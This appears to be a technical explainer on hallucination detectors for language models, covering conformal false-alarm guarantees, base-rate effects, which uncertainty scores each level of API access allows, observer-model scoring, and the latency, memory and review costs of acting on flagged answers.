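Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use conformal p-values to limit how often a detector flags right answers. The method needs a calibration set of cases already judged right. For a score where higher means riskier, the p-value of a new answer is

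p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration cases)

Suppose four of 99 calibration cases score at least as high as the new answer. The new answer's p-value is then (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. A rule that flags every answer with a p-value of 0.10 or less would flag this one. If future right answers resemble the calibration cases, the rule will flag at most 10% of them on average.

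That average is over all the calibration sets the user might have collected. With 99 cases, the true rate for one set could easily be from 5% to 16%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

Combining several scores makes false alarms more likely. With four independent scores, flagging an answer whenever any p-value is 0.10 or less would flag 34% of right answers. The method therefore sorts the p-values and applies stricter limits. For four scores and a 10% target for false alarms, it flags an answer if the smallest p-value is at most 0.012, the second smallest at most 0.024, the third at most 0.036, or the largest at most 0.048. These limits work even when the scores are correlated, and the full method tightens them slightly to allow for the limited size of the calibration set.

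With enough calibration data, the 10% limit on false alarms holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, not just on average. The researchers acknowledge that the 1,000 cases in their main tests were too few for this. They also adjusted the cutoffs empirically to reach a 10% false-alarm rate, so their results measure how many errors the method catches at that rate but don't test whether the guarantee holds in practice.

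In tests on four open-weight models, the method used scores that need 20 samples per question. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 57% to 71% of the questions likely to produce wrong answers on CoQA, and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. The calibration step would work equally well with a single-sample score, but the catch rates might be very different.

The guarantee assumes that future right answers come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If users start asking harder questions, the detector may rate right answers as riskier, and the false-alarm rate can rise above 10% without warning. The guarantee also depends on how answers are labeled. The researchers used word overlap with a reference to decide which answers were right, so the guarantee does not cover correct paraphrases that this test rejects.

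A user who cares more about missed errors could calibrate on wrong answers instead, but reducing missed errors increases false flags, and vice versa. For example, suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong answers and falsely flags 30% of right ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 77%, similar to fDBD's on mathematics problems in the main tests. Limiting false flags to 10% would lower its catch rate to 41%, while catching 90% of wrong answers would mean flagging 59% of right ones.

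### The same detector with fewer errors to find

The value of a flag also depends on how often the model is wrong. The table applies the 70%/30% detector to 1,000 answers from a fairly reliable model and 1,000 from a much weaker one.

| | 50 wrong answers | 400 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 35 | 280 |
| Right answers flagged | 285 | 180 |
| Total flagged | 320 | 460 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 11% | 61% |
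| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 2.2% | 22% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in both columns. In each case, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. An error is then likely if the odds were close to even before the flag, but not if they were 1 to 19.

As models improve, a larger share of flags will therefore be false alarms unless detectors improve too. A stricter threshold helps only partly. At a threshold that flags 5% of right answers, the detector would flag about 61 of the reliable model's 1,000 answers, of which 14 would be wrong. More than three quarters of the flags would still be false alarms, and the detector would miss 36 of the 50 errors. Errors may also become harder to detect if better models stop making the mistakes that were easiest to catch.

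Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, found a similar problem with a trained detector on RAGTruth, where error rates range from about 9% for GPT-4 to over 50% for weaker models. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 was 0.74 to 0.76 across all the models, but about 0.40 for the two models with error rates near 10%. Part of this drop occurs because rarer errors lower F1 even if the detector catches the same share of errors and falsely flags the same share of correct output.

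### Which scores can a user compute?

| What the user can read | Scores available |
|---|---|
| Text only | None of the single-sample scores directly |
| Probability of each chosen token | Sequence probability, perplexity |
| Probabilities of the top 10 to 20 candidates | EPR, maximum softmax probability, gaps between candidates |
| All raw logits | Energy, spilled energy |
| Last hidden state and language-head weights | NCI, fDBD |
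| Hidden states from earlier layers | Chain-of-Embedding, HIDE |
| Attention weights as well as other signals | RAUQ, D2HScore |

The logit gap, a close relative of fDBD, needs only the third level of access. When Moslonka and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's interface returned up to 20 candidates per token, which is enough to compute the gap between the first and twentieth candidates. This gap outperformed entropy in Zhou and colleagues' tests of reasoning models.

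Many commercial models no longer provide even this much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026 developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so their users cannot get token probabilities. With GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which do, a developer could turn off the built-in reasoning and ask for written steps in the answer instead, though this might make the answers less accurate.

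Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface. In that mode, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves their field empty without returning an error, so a detector could stop working unnoticed. Newer Claude models also reject temperatures below 1 in this mode, which rules out the greedy decoding used in most tests of NCI and fDBD. This document covers only the compatibility mode, not Anthropic's own interface.

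Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply on Google's forum, apparently from staff, confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models. Another user reported that the feature had worked until the day of the post, then began returning errors (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*).

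### Scoring a closed model's text with an open one

The workaround mentioned earlier is to pass the finished text through a second, open-weight model. This takes one forward pass and makes every score in the table available.

The drawback is that the scores reflect the second model's uncertainty rather than the closed model's. A correct answer will look doubtful if it depends on an obscure fact that the smaller second model doesn't know, and a falsehood that both models have learned will look safe. But the second model can help when it knows better, because it will give the mistaken words a low probability.

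NCI and fDBD are poorly suited to this use because both measure how strongly a model favors its top token. Suppose the closed model wrote that the capital of Australia is "Sydney", and the second model gives "Canberra" a high probability. Perplexity would rise because "Sydney" has a low probability, but fDBD would still indicate a reliable answer because it measures how strongly the second model favors "Canberra". The version of NCI that uses the weight vector of the token in the text would avoid this problem, but Liu and colleagues note that fDBD does not easily adapt in the same way.

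Cui and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first training the second model to imitate the closed one:

1. Ask the closed model each training question several times and keep the responses that agree best with one another.
2. Train the small model to write similar responses, until another network can no longer tell the two models' responses apart.
3. Have the small model read each new answer from the closed model, and compute uncertainty from its largest logits.

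The reported average AUROC improvement is 18.2% over the strongest methods that need only text, in some cases with a small model 1% the size of the closed one. The tests covered question answering, not mathematics. The method requires training, and the small model may need retraining whenever the provider updates the closed one.

Rathmayr and colleagues run the supplied documents, the question and the answer through a second model, the observer, which isn't meant to imitate the original model. A logistic regression trained on 15,090 labelled answers then predicts from the observer's hidden states whether the documents support the answer. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the detector had an AUROC of 88% to 89% on RAGTruth answers from six models. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC on that model's answers by only about 2 points.

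The AUROC within single tasks was still 77% to 88%, so the task-recognition shortcut that inflated SAPLMA's score on RAGTruth does not explain most of this result. The method probably works because the observer can compare the answer with the documents, which makes the original model's confidence unnecessary. Mathematics problems come with no such documents, so these results are only weak evidence of how well the method would work on reasoning tasks.

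### Delay and memory

NCI and fDBD add about 2% to the time per token, so delay is a minor concern. The table compares them with perplexity in the same test, which Liu and colleagues ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Added time for a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 31.94 | – |
| NCI | 32.54 | 0.12 seconds |
| fDBD, 1,000 alternatives | 32.71 | 0.15 seconds |
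| Perplexity | 32.88 | 0.19 seconds |

Generating the answer takes about 6.4 seconds. Perplexity requires less arithmetic than fDBD but was slightly slower here, so the differences between the three probably reflect the software or chance variation. The model has already done most of the necessary computation by multiplying the hidden state by every token's weights. 1,000 alternatives are less than 1% of a 128,000-token vocabulary.

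Reading the text with a second model takes longer, but still much less time than generating more answers. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds per response with the smallest observer model and 198 with the largest, also on an A100.

Memory depends on what the detector has to keep. NCI and fDBD use only the current token's last hidden state and a running average, so they need almost no extra storage. Other methods may need far more. Consider a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each number taking two bytes:

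- Keeping the hidden states from every layer takes about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token answer.
- Keeping every attention weight takes about 1 gigabyte for a 1,000-token answer and 100 gigabytes for a 10,000-token one, because each token has a weight for every token before it.

Detectors can often avoid storing all the attention weights by summarising them as they go. RAUQ needs only each head's weight on the previous token, which takes about 2 kilobytes per token in this model. But fast attention software usually doesn't store the weights, so reading them may require a slower version.

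In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) found that reading every layer for a trained detector added 18.4 megabytes of temporary memory and 0.3 milliseconds per token on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Answers had at most 256 tokens, so these measurements don't cover long reasoning.

### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response to a flag is to abstain. With the 70%/30% detector and a 5% error rate, withholding every flagged answer raises the accuracy of the rest from 95% to 97.8%. But for every 1,000 answers, the system withholds 285 right ones to stop 35 wrong ones. That may be reasonable for questions about drug doses, but few people would accept it from a general chatbot.

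Looking up evidence is less drastic, because a correct answer can pass the check. It is most useful when the model lacks a fact. In the small financial-report test by Moslonka and colleagues, entropy was a fairly good sign that the model had not seen the relevant pages. Retrieval won't help much with an arithmetic error, where a calculator or a second attempt is more useful. A system that retrieves evidence only for flagged answers will also leave confident false answers unchecked.

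Sampling again takes more computation, and it helps only if the system has a good way to choose between the answers. Keeping the answer with the lowest risk score is a poor way to choose, because these scores are much less reliable for comparing answers to the same question. A score may also become less informative if developers optimise a model against it.

A system can also use the detector to stop partway through an answer. In Badu's tests, the detector's risk score crossed its threshold about 1.2 tokens after a factual error began, and stopping there saved only 18 tokens on average. About 28% of the tokens it flagged as part of a false name or other entity were false alarms. Badu notes that stopping also has drawbacks, such as needless interruptions and the work of starting again.

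Human review can catch errors that no automatic check would find, but it is slow. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would see about eight right answers for every wrong one and might start approving answers without much thought.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on its cost and the cost of a missed error. Suppose a review costs $2, always finds the error, and saves $50 when the answer is wrong. At a 5% error rate, reviewing a flagged answer saves $5.47 on average and reviewing an unflagged one saves $1.10, so only flagged answers are worth reviewing. With the weaker model, even an unflagged answer has a 22% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it saves $11 on average. The team should then check every answer, and the detector is useful only for deciding which to check first.
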